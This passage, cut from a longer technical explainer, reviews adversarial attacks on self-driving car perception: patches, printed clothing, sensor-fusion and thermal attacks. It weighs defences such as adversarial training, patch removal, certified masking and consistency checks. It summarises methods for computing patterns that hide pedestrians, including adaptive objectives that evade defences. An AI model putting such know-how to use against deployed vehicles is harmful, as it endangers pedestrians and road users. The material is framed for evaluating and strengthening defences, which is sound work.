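| Detector missed the dummy in at least half the frames | 41 | 9 |
| Tracker lost the dummy for more than half a second | 18 | 4 |
| Car braked late or not at all | 7 | 1 |
| Car hit the dummy | 3 | 0 |

The collision rate with the computed pattern is 5% per encounter (95% confidence interval 1% to 14%). Even if the patterns were equally harmful, all three collisions would fall in the computed group about 12% of the time, so the team needs more runs before attributing the collisions to the computed pattern, although its effect on the detector is already clear.

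To find out what saved the car in the table's other 38 encounters in which the detector mostly failed, the team can use Wong and colleagues' method of switching off one component at a time in a simulator. If the car depends on a single rule or sensor, the team should repeat the encounter tests whenever an update changes that part, even if the detector stays the same.

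## Making the detector itself harder to fool

A tracker can compensate when the detector misses a pedestrian for a few frames, but not when it misses the pedestrian for almost the whole approach. Developers therefore try to make the detector fail less often. They can widen its training data, train it against attacks, remove suspicious areas from the picture before detection, or mask the picture in a way that comes with a mathematical proof. The first two methods require extra work only during training. The other two add computing time to every frame, and the last can multiply it a hundredfold.

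### Wider training data

The cheapest step is to add images of whatever the detector gets wrong, such as people in reflective strips, trucks in odd paint or streets in low sun. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average error over the training images,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the detector's output for image $x$, $y$ is the correct set of boxes and $L$ measures the error. Rare images hardly affect this average. If 50 of 100,000 pedestrians wear reflective strips, they make up 0.05% of it, and the detector can fail on all of them at almost no cost. Adding 2,000 more raises their share to 2%, so errors on them count forty times as much. The detector runs as fast as before. Developers should still check that misses and phantoms haven't increased on ordinary images.

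Retraining works for accidental disguise because next winter's runners will look much like last winter's. It helps less against an attacker, who can make a new pattern after each retraining, as with the striped trucks. A patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, so no training set could cover all the possible combinations.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. The team rendered people in shirts and trousers with either a random texture or an optimised one. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 88.5 out of 100 with the random texture and 0.03 with the optimised one. More training on strange clothes could hardly have helped this detector, since it already detected people wearing them. A second detector, FCOS, scored only 63.7 with random textures, so wider data might help it in ordinary use, but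 its score with optimised textures was also close to zero. This evidence is indirect, because the team didn't retrain either detector on random clothes.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training computes new attacks throughout the training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, give the standard objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\mathcal{B}(\delta)\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

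The inner loop, which is the attack, keeps the weights fixed and looks for the change $\delta$ to the image that causes the largest error while its size $\mathcal{B}(\delta)$ stays within the limit $\epsilon$. The software adjusts the pixels step by step, much as it would to compute a patch, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. The outer loop then keeps $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. The next attack targets the new weights, so the detector trains on patterns aimed at its current weaknesses.

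Running ten attack steps for every adjustment of the weights would make training take about eleven times as much computation. PBCAT avoids this by using each pass through the network to calculate both the next change to the pattern and the next change to the weights. It uses each batch of images eight times in a row and makes correspondingly fewer passes over the collection. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that trained only against faint noise. Neither method adds computing time once the detector is in use.

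PBCAT trains a detector against two kinds of change at once. It adds faint noise of at most 4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale to the whole image, and a stronger patch of up to 64 steps at a random position on about half of the objects. For a person 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the patch is a square of about 30 pixels. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the half where changes affect the error most. The patch's position has to vary because the detector could otherwise learn to infer the bounding box's location from it.

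Li and colleagues then attacked the defended detector with a patch and two clothing textures that they hadn't used to train it. They optimised each one against that detector.

| Faster R-CNN trained on | Ordinary photographs | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Clothing texture from 2022 | Camouflage-like texture from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
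| PBCAT's mixture | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The protection lowered the detector's score on ordinary photographs of people by 0.8 points. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for all 80 kinds of object in the training collection. The protection is also far from complete, since the same detector scored 92.5 on rendered people when not under attack.

Both parts of the mixture matter. A detector trained on square patches alone scored only 1.6 against the 2022 texture. In a version with 16 small squares per patch, doubling the patch's width cut the score against that texture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that large, strong patches destroy so much of the object that too little is left for the detector to learn from.

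The gains vary between detectors. FCOS reached only 26.0 against the camouflage-like texture, and DN-DETR, a transformer, only 16.8 against the 2022 texture. The team didn't test YOLO models because the method starts from an adversarially trained feature-extracting network, and none was available for YOLO. A company using YOLO would have to train one first.

Zhang and colleagues show how such training can fail. They printed several sets of clothes and filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles 4 metres from the camera. Clothes optimised against an undefended Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from a noise-trained version in 5.5% of frames, but clothes optimised against the noise-trained version itself did so in 76.6%. The noise-trained version also tended to do worse as the wearer moved away, probably because it was weak at detecting small figures, which would be a serious drawback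 in a car. The team didn't test PBCAT, although the two papers share several authors.

Adversarial training may also help with accidental disguise. With random clothing textures, the noise-trained FCOS scored 91.6 and the ordinary one scored 63.7. The two versions also differed in other parts of their training, so the noise may not explain the whole difference.

### Finding and removing the patch

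A third approach leaves the detector unchanged and removes patches from the image first. In Segment and Complete, published in 2022, a network marks every pixel that seems to belong to a patch. A second step turns the ragged outline into a complete shape, and the software blanks out that area. If the patch was on someone's chest, the detector can still use the head and legs to detect the person.

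*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with ten others, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The table lists four of the methods. The fourth column shows the gain for GNAP, a patch made to look like a natural picture.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average precision under attack | Gain against GNAP | Time per image |
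|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | | |
| Segment and Complete | A network marks patch pixels | 60.9 | 0.0 | 44 ms |
| NAPGuard | A second detector draws boxes around patches | 75.9 | 7.8 | 459 ms |
| PAD | Compares areas by information content and compression | 76.1 | 9.7 | About 30 s |
| NutNet | A generative model picks out areas unlike normal images | 76.5 | 7.0 | 71 ms |

All four defenses help a great deal against conspicuous patches. Even the fastest takes longer than the 33 milliseconds between video frames, though a car's computer may run at a different speed from the test machine. Li and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs with Segment and Complete.

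Natural-looking patches are harder to find. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training data that contains too few of them. They found little difference in fine detail between natural and garish patches, although researchers had assumed that natural patches were harder to find because they contain less detail. GNAP, a natural-looking patch, is also a weak attack. The undefended detectors still scored 73.5 against it, so making a patch look natural still removes much of its effect.

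Retraining on the study's large patch collection improved Segment and Complete from 70.0 to 76.9 against GNAP. Against two kinds of patch that weren't in the collection, it improved from 4.2 to 71.3 and from 34.3 to 64.5. A patch finder only has to learn what patches look like, and this seems to carry over to new patches, at least when their makers aren't trying to evade the finder.

Removing an adversarial pattern doesn't work when the pattern covers a whole garment, because the person is removed with it. On Zhang and colleagues' rendered people in harmless random textures, adding Segment and Complete lowered average precision from 88.5 to 48.5, so the defence itself caused misses. With real printed clothes, attack success rates were the same with and without the defence for all four sets, which suggests that it never removed anything that mattered. Similarly, PAD sometimes mistook people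 for patches in Zheng and colleagues' tests with printed patches.

The useful measure of patch-removal software is how many people the detector finds after the software has cleaned the image. Accuracy at finding patches, which developers sometimes advertise, is a poor guide because NAPGuard located patches best but NutNet prevented more attacks.

### A proof for image classifiers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the result. The best-known one for patches, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), works on image classifiers rather than detectors. It covers parts of the picture with masks in two rounds and compares the classifier's answers.

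Take a picture divided into ten vertical strips, and an attacker who can alter any two neighbouring strips. Three masks are enough: A hides strips 1 to 4, B hides 4 to 7 and C hides 7 to 10. Neighbouring masks share a strip, so wherever the two altered strips are, at least one mask hides both. In general, if the patch is up to $p$ strips wide and each mask starts $s$ strips after the last, the masks must be at least

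$$m = p + s - 1$$

strips wide, which here gives $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$.

Suppose the picture shows a stop sign, and the attacker alters strips 5 and 6 so that the classifier labels it "speed limit". In the first round, the software applies one mask at a time. Masks A and C leave the altered strips visible, and the label stays "speed limit". Mask B hides them, and the label changes to "stop". If all three labels had matched, the software would have accepted that label.

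Because the answers differ, the software checks the minority answer in a second round. It keeps mask B in place and adds each of the three masks in turn. The altered strips stay hidden throughout, so the classifier answers "stop" every time and the software accepts that answer. If mask A had produced a false minority answer such as "give way", the software would have rejected it, because adding mask B would hide the altered strips and change the answer to "stop", so the answers under A would not all agree.

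The proof's only condition is that the classifier answers correctly under every pair of masks on the unaltered picture, which a tester can check. The software can then return an answer in only three ways, and the answer is correct in all three.

1. **All first-round answers agree.** One of the masks hides the patch and so gives the right answer. If the others agree with it, they are right too.
2. **A minority answer survives the second round.** One of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right answer. Since all the second-round answers agree with the minority answer, it must be right.
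3. **No minority answer survives, and the software returns the majority answer.** If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would have given a minority answer. Every second-round answer under that mask would have been right, so they would all have agreed, and the software would already have returned the right answer.

This argument holds whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows. But checking the condition requires the correct label, so the method certifies a share of labelled test pictures. A user in the field can't use it to check whether a new picture is safe.

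In the main tests, the pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels, and the software used 36 masks. Against a square patch of 2% of the picture, or 32 by 32 pixels, the formula gives masks of 64 by 64 pixels. A pair of them hides at most 16% of the picture. These are the results for the best classifier on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes:

| Largest patch allowed | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
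|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The same classifier without the defence had an accuracy of 84.8%, so the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by about one percentage point. The certified share falls to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% for one covering 25%. In a smaller test, allowing any rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, instead of only squares, cut the share from 68.2% to 49.8%. The full method took 672 milliseconds per picture. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3%.

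Later work has mostly dealt with speed, training and wider use. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to the network's intermediate results instead of the picture, to save computation. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) trains the classifier to cope with masked pictures, an ability the proof depends on. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masking to classifiers that give several labels per picture, and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified method for a single label.

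### From classifiers to detectors

A detector has to find many objects, so the software can't simply compare one answer per mask. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. For each line, the software blanks out one side, runs an ordinary detector on the other, and then swaps the sides. If someone wears a patch on the chest, blanking out everything above a line at the waist leaves only the legs, and the detector may recognise a person from those. The software doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape.

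This produces many partial boxes for the same person. The software discards a partial box if a box from the full picture covers more than a share $\tau$ of it, then merges the rest. An attacker could try to create a false box that makes the software discard the box around the legs, but the proof limits what this can achieve. Suppose the person's true box has 4,000 pixels, the partial box around the legs has 2,400 pixels, all inside the true box, and $\tau$ is 0.6. To remove the legs' box, a false box must cover more than 1,440 of its pixels, which is more than 36% of the person's true box. The output therefore contains a "person" box on the pedestrian whether or not the legs' box is discarded.

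The guarantee uses a looser standard than ordinary detection scoring, because it only requires a box of the right class to cover part of the object. A box far larger than a person would still count as detecting them. The guarantee also covers only missed objects, so a patch can still make the detector report objects that aren't there.

ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects as the earlier DetectorGuard and performed about 1% worse on ordinary images. DetectorGuard had certified only about 30% of the objects in one standard collection and 10% in another, even against a patch covering 1% of the picture and placed far from the object.

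In uncertified tests with one strong patch, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision for YOLOv3 of 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. NutNet's higher score applies only to the patches tested, whereas an object certified by ObjectSeeker stays detected whatever the patch contains.

The method requires a lot of computation. With 30 lines in each direction, as in Zheng and colleagues' tests, the software runs the detector 121 times per frame. At the speeds reported for YOLO26, that would take 0.2 to 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 to 20 metres.

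### What the proofs don't cover

Both proofs hold only if a mask can hide every altered pixel and still leave enough of the object visible. Full-body camouflage makes this impossible, because any mask that hides the clothes also hides the wearer. Glare that covers the whole picture does the same.

Even a patch covering 1% of the image can be too large. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 20,700 pixels, enough to cover a distant pedestrian of 40 by 100 pixels five times over. Buyers should ask for certified rates broken down by the object's size in the image, because a car has to detect pedestrians while they are still distant.

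Masking does not help against mirrors and illusions, because there is no altered patch to cover. A reflection or poster of a person still looks like a person under every mask, and no mask can reveal an obstacle behind a mirror. These cases need different checks, such as MirrorGuard's geometric test for lidar or the GhostBusters checks for projected signs.

### Attackers who know the defence

The measured robustness of any defence without a proof depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although the developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

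Such failures often happen because a defence blocks the attacker's calculation without removing the weakness. An attacker normally follows the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel. Defensive distillation, an early method for classifiers, made these gradients smaller by a factor of $10^{30}$. According to the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, it cut the success of attacks on one network from 95% to below 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later broke it by calculating the gradient at an earlier point in the network, where it hadn't vanished. If a defence includes a step with no gradient, such as blanking out an area, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation during the calculation.

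Attackers can also add the defence to their objective. Against a patch finder, they can minimise

$$L = L_{\text{hide}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{find}},$$

where $L_{\text{hide}}$ is the detector's score for the person, $L_{\text{find}}$ is the finder's score for the patch, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks easily bypassed Segment and Complete but had little effect on PAD. They attribute this to PAD's complex model, which makes the gradients hard to use. That is weak reassurance, because a better approximation might solve the problem.

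An attack doesn't have to target one particular defence. Zhang and colleagues designed a single set of clothes against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: the undefended one, the noise-trained one, and one that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. The table gives the share of video frames in which each version missed the wearer.

| Defence | Clothes computed on the undefended detector | Clothes computed on three versions |
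|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Training against noise | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Suppressing areas with unusually disordered pixels (IDBD) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Smoothing areas with abrupt changes (LGS) | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The new clothes beat both IDBD and LGS, even though neither was among the three versions. A test with only the first set would have made three of these defences look useful.

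### What to ask before buying a defence

The table lists the minimum a buyer should ask for and applies it to PBCAT, one of the stronger recent defences.

| Evidence to ask for | What the PBCAT paper provides |
|---|---|
| The size, position and number of patterns the defence should withstand | Yes for training, with three published attacks for testing |
| Results without the defence on the same images | Yes |
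| Patterns optimised against the complete defended system | Yes, with full access to the model |
| Longer and repeated searches, to show that the attack had reached its limit | Not for the clothing attacks, which kept their original settings |
| Patterns transferred from other models, which should do less damage than direct ones | Yes, though the table's headings are ambiguous |
| Misses and phantoms on ordinary images, including odd but harmless clothes | Partly: overall scores for people, but no separate count of phantoms |
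| Printed patterns computed against this defence, filmed at several distances and angles | No |
| Results per encounter | No |
| Time per frame on the product's own computer | Not measured, though the method adds no step |
| An attempt to break it by people who didn't build it | No, but the code is public |

The fifth row checks whether the testers' direct attack was strong enough. A direct attack uses more information than a transferred one, so if the transferred pattern does more damage, the direct attack was too weak. Li and colleagues state that transferred patches did less damage. But if their table's axes are reversed, a patch transferred from DN-DETR lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 69.2, below the 77.6 from the direct attack. A buyer should ask which way the axes run.

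The most important gap is that Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT on printed clothes designed to fool it. They used four videos from the teams that designed the two clothing attacks, and the clothes in them date from before PBCAT. PBCAT found the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no rate. The test is therefore similar to the one in which noise training held the attack's success rate to 5.5%, before clothes designed against the noise-trained detector raised it to 76.6%.

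The PBCAT paper argues that simulated tests are enough because attacks usually get weaker when printed. Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. In simulation, a patch remover called Jedi scored best of nine defences against the shared clothes. With the real clothes it came fifth, and the detector missed the wearer in 87.5% of frames. A buyer considering PBCAT should have patterns for a shirt and trousers computed against the trained detector, print them, and film them alongside a scrambled copy.

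## Checking the camera against other sensors, time and geometry

A pattern defeats a camera's detector by changing the light that reaches the camera. It may not affect sensors that measure other things, such as the time a laser pulse takes to return or the heat of a body. Software can also check whether detected objects move and change size as real ones do. Unlike masking and patch removal, these methods can help with mirrors, glare and flat pictures.

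### What each sensor measures

Lidar supplies its own infrared light, so it works in the dark. It records the shape of a surface but very little of its colour, so stickers and paint barely change the points it measures, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance, direction and speed towards or away from the car. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, describes radar as robust in fog and rain but poor at telling apart objects in similar directions. At a distance of 30 metres, a radar that resolves 4 degrees can't separate a pedestrian from a parked car 2 metres to the side. Its speed measurement helps least with someone crossing at a right angle, because they approach the car no faster than stationary objects such as lamp posts.

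A thermal camera records heat radiation, so people stand out on a cold night. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) write in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* that infrared sensors overcome glare and fog. But glass blocks most heat radiation, so a thermal camera can't detect a person standing behind the glass wall of a bus shelter.

A stereo pair works out distance from the shift between two ordinary images. Both cameras lose the pedestrian in the same glare or darkness.

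Light waves vibrate at right angles to their path. Sunlight vibrates equally in all such directions, but light reflected from glass or water vibrates more strongly in one of them. A polarisation camera measures this difference with tiny filters over its pixels, which can reveal a pane of glass. It helps little against glare from a low sun on a wet road. By the standard formulas for reflection from water, the best filter setting weakens the reflection, relative to the rest of the picture, by 31% when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, but by only 9% when it is at 3 degrees.

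In the table below, entries that name a source are based on that source. The others are predictions from physics, which a team should test on its own sensors.

| Hazard | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera | Stereo pair | Polarisation camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint or print | Cao and colleagues: points barely change | Little change | Chen and colleagues: heat-masking patches hide people; ordinary ink does little | Depth stays correct, but the detector can still fail | Responds to gloss more than colour |
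| Retroreflective strips | Very strong return | Little change | Body heat still visible | Strips overexposed in both images | No clear prediction |
| Mirror | Yahia and colleagues: cone hidden in 8 of 8 runs; phantoms too | Same errors likely, since the metal layer reflects radio waves | Bouferroum and colleagues: phantom lacks a heat signature | Yao and colleagues: fails | Weak clue, since metal hardly polarises light |
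| Glass | Passes through head-on, reflects at shallow angles | Partly passes through | Pane hides the person behind it | Yao and colleagues: fails | Strongest clue about 56 degrees from head-on |
| Glare | Little effect, unless the sun shines into the sensor | No effect | Zhu and colleagues: overcomes it | Both cameras affected | Little help with a low sun |
| Flat picture | Guide Auto: car with lidar stopped for a painted wall in 6 of 6 tests | Nassi and colleagues: nothing solid to detect in a projection | No body heat | Yao and colleagues: works if the picture has texture | LCD screens give off polarised light |

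The entries from Cao and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues are general statements, not measurements of that hazard. Bouferroum and colleagues add that warm surroundings, rain, a dirty lens and small or distant mirrors weaken the thermal check.

A sensor helps only if the system acts on its data. In the insurers' clothing test, two of the three cars had radar, but two didn't slow at all for the reflective strips. At least one car with radar therefore failed to slow, although the strips should have had little effect on its radar.

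### How fusion decides when sensors disagree

Khan and colleagues describe two main fusion designs. Early fusion combines the sensors' data before detection, usually in a single neural network. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches their bounding boxes. It projects the lidar's box into the camera image and treats it and the camera's box as one object if their intersection over union exceeds a threshold.

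A simple misalignment can cause a failed match between sensors. If the lidar's mounting has shifted by 1 degree, its box for a pedestrian 30 metres away is off by half a metre to the side, about the width of a person. The software then registers two objects, each detected by only one sensor.

Late fusion often uses fixed rules, which engineers find easier to inspect and to combine with safety limits, according to Cao and colleagues. A network that fuses the data earlier may be more accurate, but how it responds when sensors disagree depends on its training. A tester can find out how it responds by blanking one sensor at a time.

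The two simplest rules are to act if either sensor reports an object, and to act only if both do. For example, a camera might miss the pedestrian in 10% of encounters and a second sensor in 20%. On each 100-metre stretch of empty road, the camera might have a 1% chance of a false alarm and the second sensor 2%. If their errors are independent, the "either" rule misses $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ of pedestrians and the "both" rule misses $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 28\%$. The "either" rule gives a false alarm on about 3% of the empty stretches, and the "both" rule on 0.02%.

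Errors often have a shared cause, however. A parked van can hide a child from every sensor, and a mirror can create a phantom for camera and lidar alike. If a shared cause makes both sensors fail in a fraction $c$ of cases, and their remaining errors are independent, the chance that both fail is

$$P_{\text{both}} = c + \frac{(p_1-c)(p_2-c)}{1-c},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their separate error rates. The table uses a shared cause in 5% of encounters for misses and on 0.5% of empty stretches for false alarms.

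| Rule | Missed, independent | Missed, shared cause | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either reports | 2% | 5.8% | 2.98% | 2.49% |
| Act only if both report | 28% | 24.2% | 0.02% | 0.51% |

The shared cause nearly triples the misses under the "either" rule and multiplies the false alarms under the "both" rule by about 25. These are the errors that a designer would choose each rule to reduce. A supplier who multiplies two error rates together should therefore have to show that the errors are independent.

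The choice also depends on how much empty road there is. Say a car has 10 critical encounters with pedestrians for every 10,000 empty stretches, and the sensors' errors are independent. The "either" rule misses 0.2 pedestrians and brakes falsely 298 times, while the "both" rule misses 2.8 and brakes falsely twice. When only the camera reports something, it is correct about 1.8 times and wrong 98 times. Ignoring these reports would mean missing those 1.8 pedestrians, almost a fifth of the total. Many designs therefore weight each sensor's reports by its reliability in the current conditions, instead of weighting all sensors equally.

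### Attacks on several sensors at once

Those error rates are averages over ordinary driving, but an attacker can look for an object that makes both sensors fail every time, as Cao and colleagues did in 2021. Paint affects only the camera, so they changed the object's shape, which alters both the picture and the lidar points. Their software started with a 3D model of a traffic cone. It moved the points of the cone's surface by about 3 cm on average, calculated the resulting image and lidar scan, and repeated these steps until both detectors failed.

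They tested a cone, a bench and a toy car in 100 recorded driving scenes. A trial counted as a success only if both the camera and lidar detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. The attack succeeded in at least 91% of scenes for every object and in 100% for the cone. Random dents of similar size succeeded in 8%, so optimising the shape mattered. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none.

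The physical evidence is more limited. The team had lost access to its test vehicle, so it printed a cone at about one-seventh scale and placed it at 20 positions in front of a real camera and lidar. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 positions and found the normal one at 19. At full scale, those positions are 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, but a car at 30 km/h needs nearly 6 metres to stop. The attack was also white-box and was tested against rule-based fusion and software that is now old. It disproved the assumption that at least one sensor always stays reliable, but it provides little evidence of how easily someone could do the same to a car on sale in 2026.

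Khan and colleagues find that few studies since then have examined fusion itself. One exception is *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), in which the attacker delays one sensor's data so that the car combines views from different moments. With a half-second delay, a car crossing ahead at 50 km/h appears in two positions 7 metres apart.

Zhu and colleagues published a related attack, CamoShift, in September 2026. It targets detectors that combine visible and infrared images and expect an object to be in the same place in both. It has two parts:

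- **A camouflaged patch.** The software computes a patch that resembles rust, dried mud or another natural surface. A second network predicts how the patch would look in infrared.
- **A shift in the infrared image.** The software cuts the object out of the infrared picture, fills the hole with invented background, and pastes the object back up to 12, 24 or 48 pixels away along each axis, depending on its size.

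A trial succeeded if the detector found the object at neither the original place nor the shifted one. Against COMO, a detector built to correct for small misalignments, the success rate ranged from 57% to 66% across four image collections. On drone photographs of vehicles, it was 64.2%, and average precision fell from 88.1 to 21.8.

The shift contributed a good deal. In an earlier version of the attack, adding it to the camouflaged patch raised the result from 44.2% to 60.2%. There is no test of the shift without the patch, so it's unclear whether the patch is needed at all. The lead over earlier attacks is also uneven. On the drone photographs, an older infrared attack called HOTCOLD reached 62.7%, although it left average precision much higher, at 54.0.

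The larger problem is that Zhu and colleagues made the shift by editing stored images. A sticker on a lorry can't move the lorry's heat several metres to the side. They say the shift represents the mismatch that arises in moving scenes when the two cameras differ in exposure or frame rate. Such mismatches do happen, but in these tests the attacker chose the size and direction of the shift. Until someone reproduces the effect with real cameras, CamoShift is better evidence of a weakness in fusion than of a practical attack. Testers can check for the weakness without an attacker by shifting the infrared images of ordinary vehicles a few pixels at a time and recording when the detector misses them.

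Three common defences lowered the attack's success rate on another detector, YOLOv8, from 78.4% to between 52.1% and 74.5%. Adversarial training was the most effective.

### Consistency over time and space

A system can also check whether a detection is physically plausible. The simplest check calculates an object's real height from its height in the image and its measured distance. If a "pedestrian" is 100 pixels tall, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and lidar puts the surface 30 metres away, the figure is 3 metres tall and probably belongs to an advertisement. A life-size poster passes this check, as does a reflection in a mirror. The distance must be measured independently of the bounding box, because software that estimates distance by assuming a height of 1.7 metres will always calculate a height of 1.7 metres.

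Another check is whether objects persist over time, since a real pedestrian doesn't suddenly appear or vanish in the middle of an open road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects in each lidar scan with those expected from earlier motion. It reports a 98% detection success rate and 91% recall for fake cars that an attacker injected with a laser.

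A mirror phantom is harder to catch this way because it moves as a reflection should for as long as the mirror stays in view. Bouferroum and colleagues tested their mirror recordings with two checks designed to counter laser attacks, and both missed all 191 phantoms.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which checks whether a bounding box moves like an object of its labelled class. A small network predicts the class from only the positions and sizes of the recent boxes. If the detector's label is "person" but the box moves like a car's, the system raises an alarm. In tests with displayed and projected adversarial patches, it detected 96% of the attacks on average.

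*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested PercepGuard against attackers who knew about it. The target was a drone that follows a person and keeps its distance by holding the person's bounding box at a constant size. When the person opens an umbrella with a computed pattern, the tracker's box shrinks to part of the umbrella, and the drone flies closer to compensate. If the box shrinks to half the proper height, a drone that started 12 metres away flies to within 6 metres.

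The team first used umbrellas designed only to shrink the box, then an adaptive version whose false boxes also change over time the way a pedestrian's box would. They also tested VOGUES, which checks whether the tracked box agrees with a separate detector and whether the body's pose makes sense. The table gives average alarm rates across four tracking models.

| Check | No attack | Ordinary umbrella | Attack that ignores the check | Adaptive attack |
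|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The adaptive attack almost eliminated PercepGuard's alarms and remained nearly as effective. On the most vulnerable tracker, its score fell only from 78.7% to 76.8%. VOGUES still raised an alarm in about half of cases, but it did so more often for an ordinary umbrella, so an operator couldn't use it in the rain.

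Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) reported in *VOGUES* that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than earlier attacks. That is an obstacle for faint changes to a picture, but much less of one for someone who can print any colours on a whole umbrella. Xie and colleagues had to adapt VOGUES to follow a single person and retrain one of its networks, so the original might do better than their version.

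One umbrella, designed without the adaptive step, drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 6 of 10 flights. It caused crashes in 6 of 10 flights with a DJI Neo and 8 of 10 with a HoverAir. A size check with an independent distance sensor might have helped, because a 1.8 m person whose bounding box had shrunk to half its height would appear to be 90 cm tall.

Attacks that move a box slightly without changing its class are also hard for these checks to detect. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed vehicle camouflage that shifts the detected box smoothly as the viewing angle changes, so the car behind brakes for a movement that never happened. According to the paper,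 fusion and consistency checks should reduce the problem but not remove it.

False alarms limit how strict any of these checks can be. Xie and colleagues quote a false alarm rate of about 5% for PercepGuard in driving scenes. Each check covers ten frames, so at 30 frames per second a car checks each object three times a second. If the errors are independent, each object triggers a false alarm about every seven seconds. Even at a rate of 0.7%, it would trigger one every 48 seconds.

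### The argument over camera-only driving

Tesla has dropped radar from its cars, while many developers of driverless cars combine cameras with lidar and radar. The simplest argument for using cameras alone is cost, and a cheaper system can go into more cars. Khan and colleagues note that cameras are cheaper than the alternatives and record fine detail, which a car needs anyway to read signs and traffic lights.

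Supporters also argue that extra sensors bring conflicting signals. The arithmetic above partly supports them, because the "either" rule nearly triples the camera's false alarms and the "both" rule nearly triples its misses. But a designer can use a less crude rule, such as giving radar little weight in a tunnel full of metal and more weight in fog. In principle, a system that can ignore a sensor loses nothing by having it, but the sensor still needs calibration, maintenance and testing, and it gives attackers another target.

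The third argument is that people drive with their eyes alone. This shows that light usually carries enough information to drive at a human standard, but a given camera and network may not extract it, as when a Tesla drove through a painted wall. Human sight is also a poor model for the hardest conditions, since most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night and buyers of automatic braking want it to help when the driver can't see well.

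The case for redundancy is strongest when the light reaching the camera carries too little information, because radar or a thermal camera may still detect a pedestrian. US regulators are investigating Tesla's crashes in poor visibility for this kind of weakness. For braking at night and in glare, the case for redundancy is therefore stronger than the case for cameras alone, provided that the second sensor can detect pedestrians and the system is allowed to brake in response.

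Public data isn't enough to measure the benefit, because cars with different sensors also differ in software, headlights, drivers and roads. In the insurers' early night tests, a camera-only Subaru did about as well as three cars with both sensors. This shows that sensor type alone doesn't determine performance, but little else.

Crash counts are also too small. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance in glare and fog, and one has half the crash rate of the other. A study would need about 70 crashes across both fleets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Tesla investigation has only nine, and there is no matching fleet to compare them with.

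A carmaker could get a clearer answer by testing the same car with its radar on and off, after retuning the software for each setup. If the camera alone fails in 10% of night encounters and the camera and radar together fail in 2%, about 140 encounters with each setup would probably be enough to detect the difference.

### What to do when the system is in doubt

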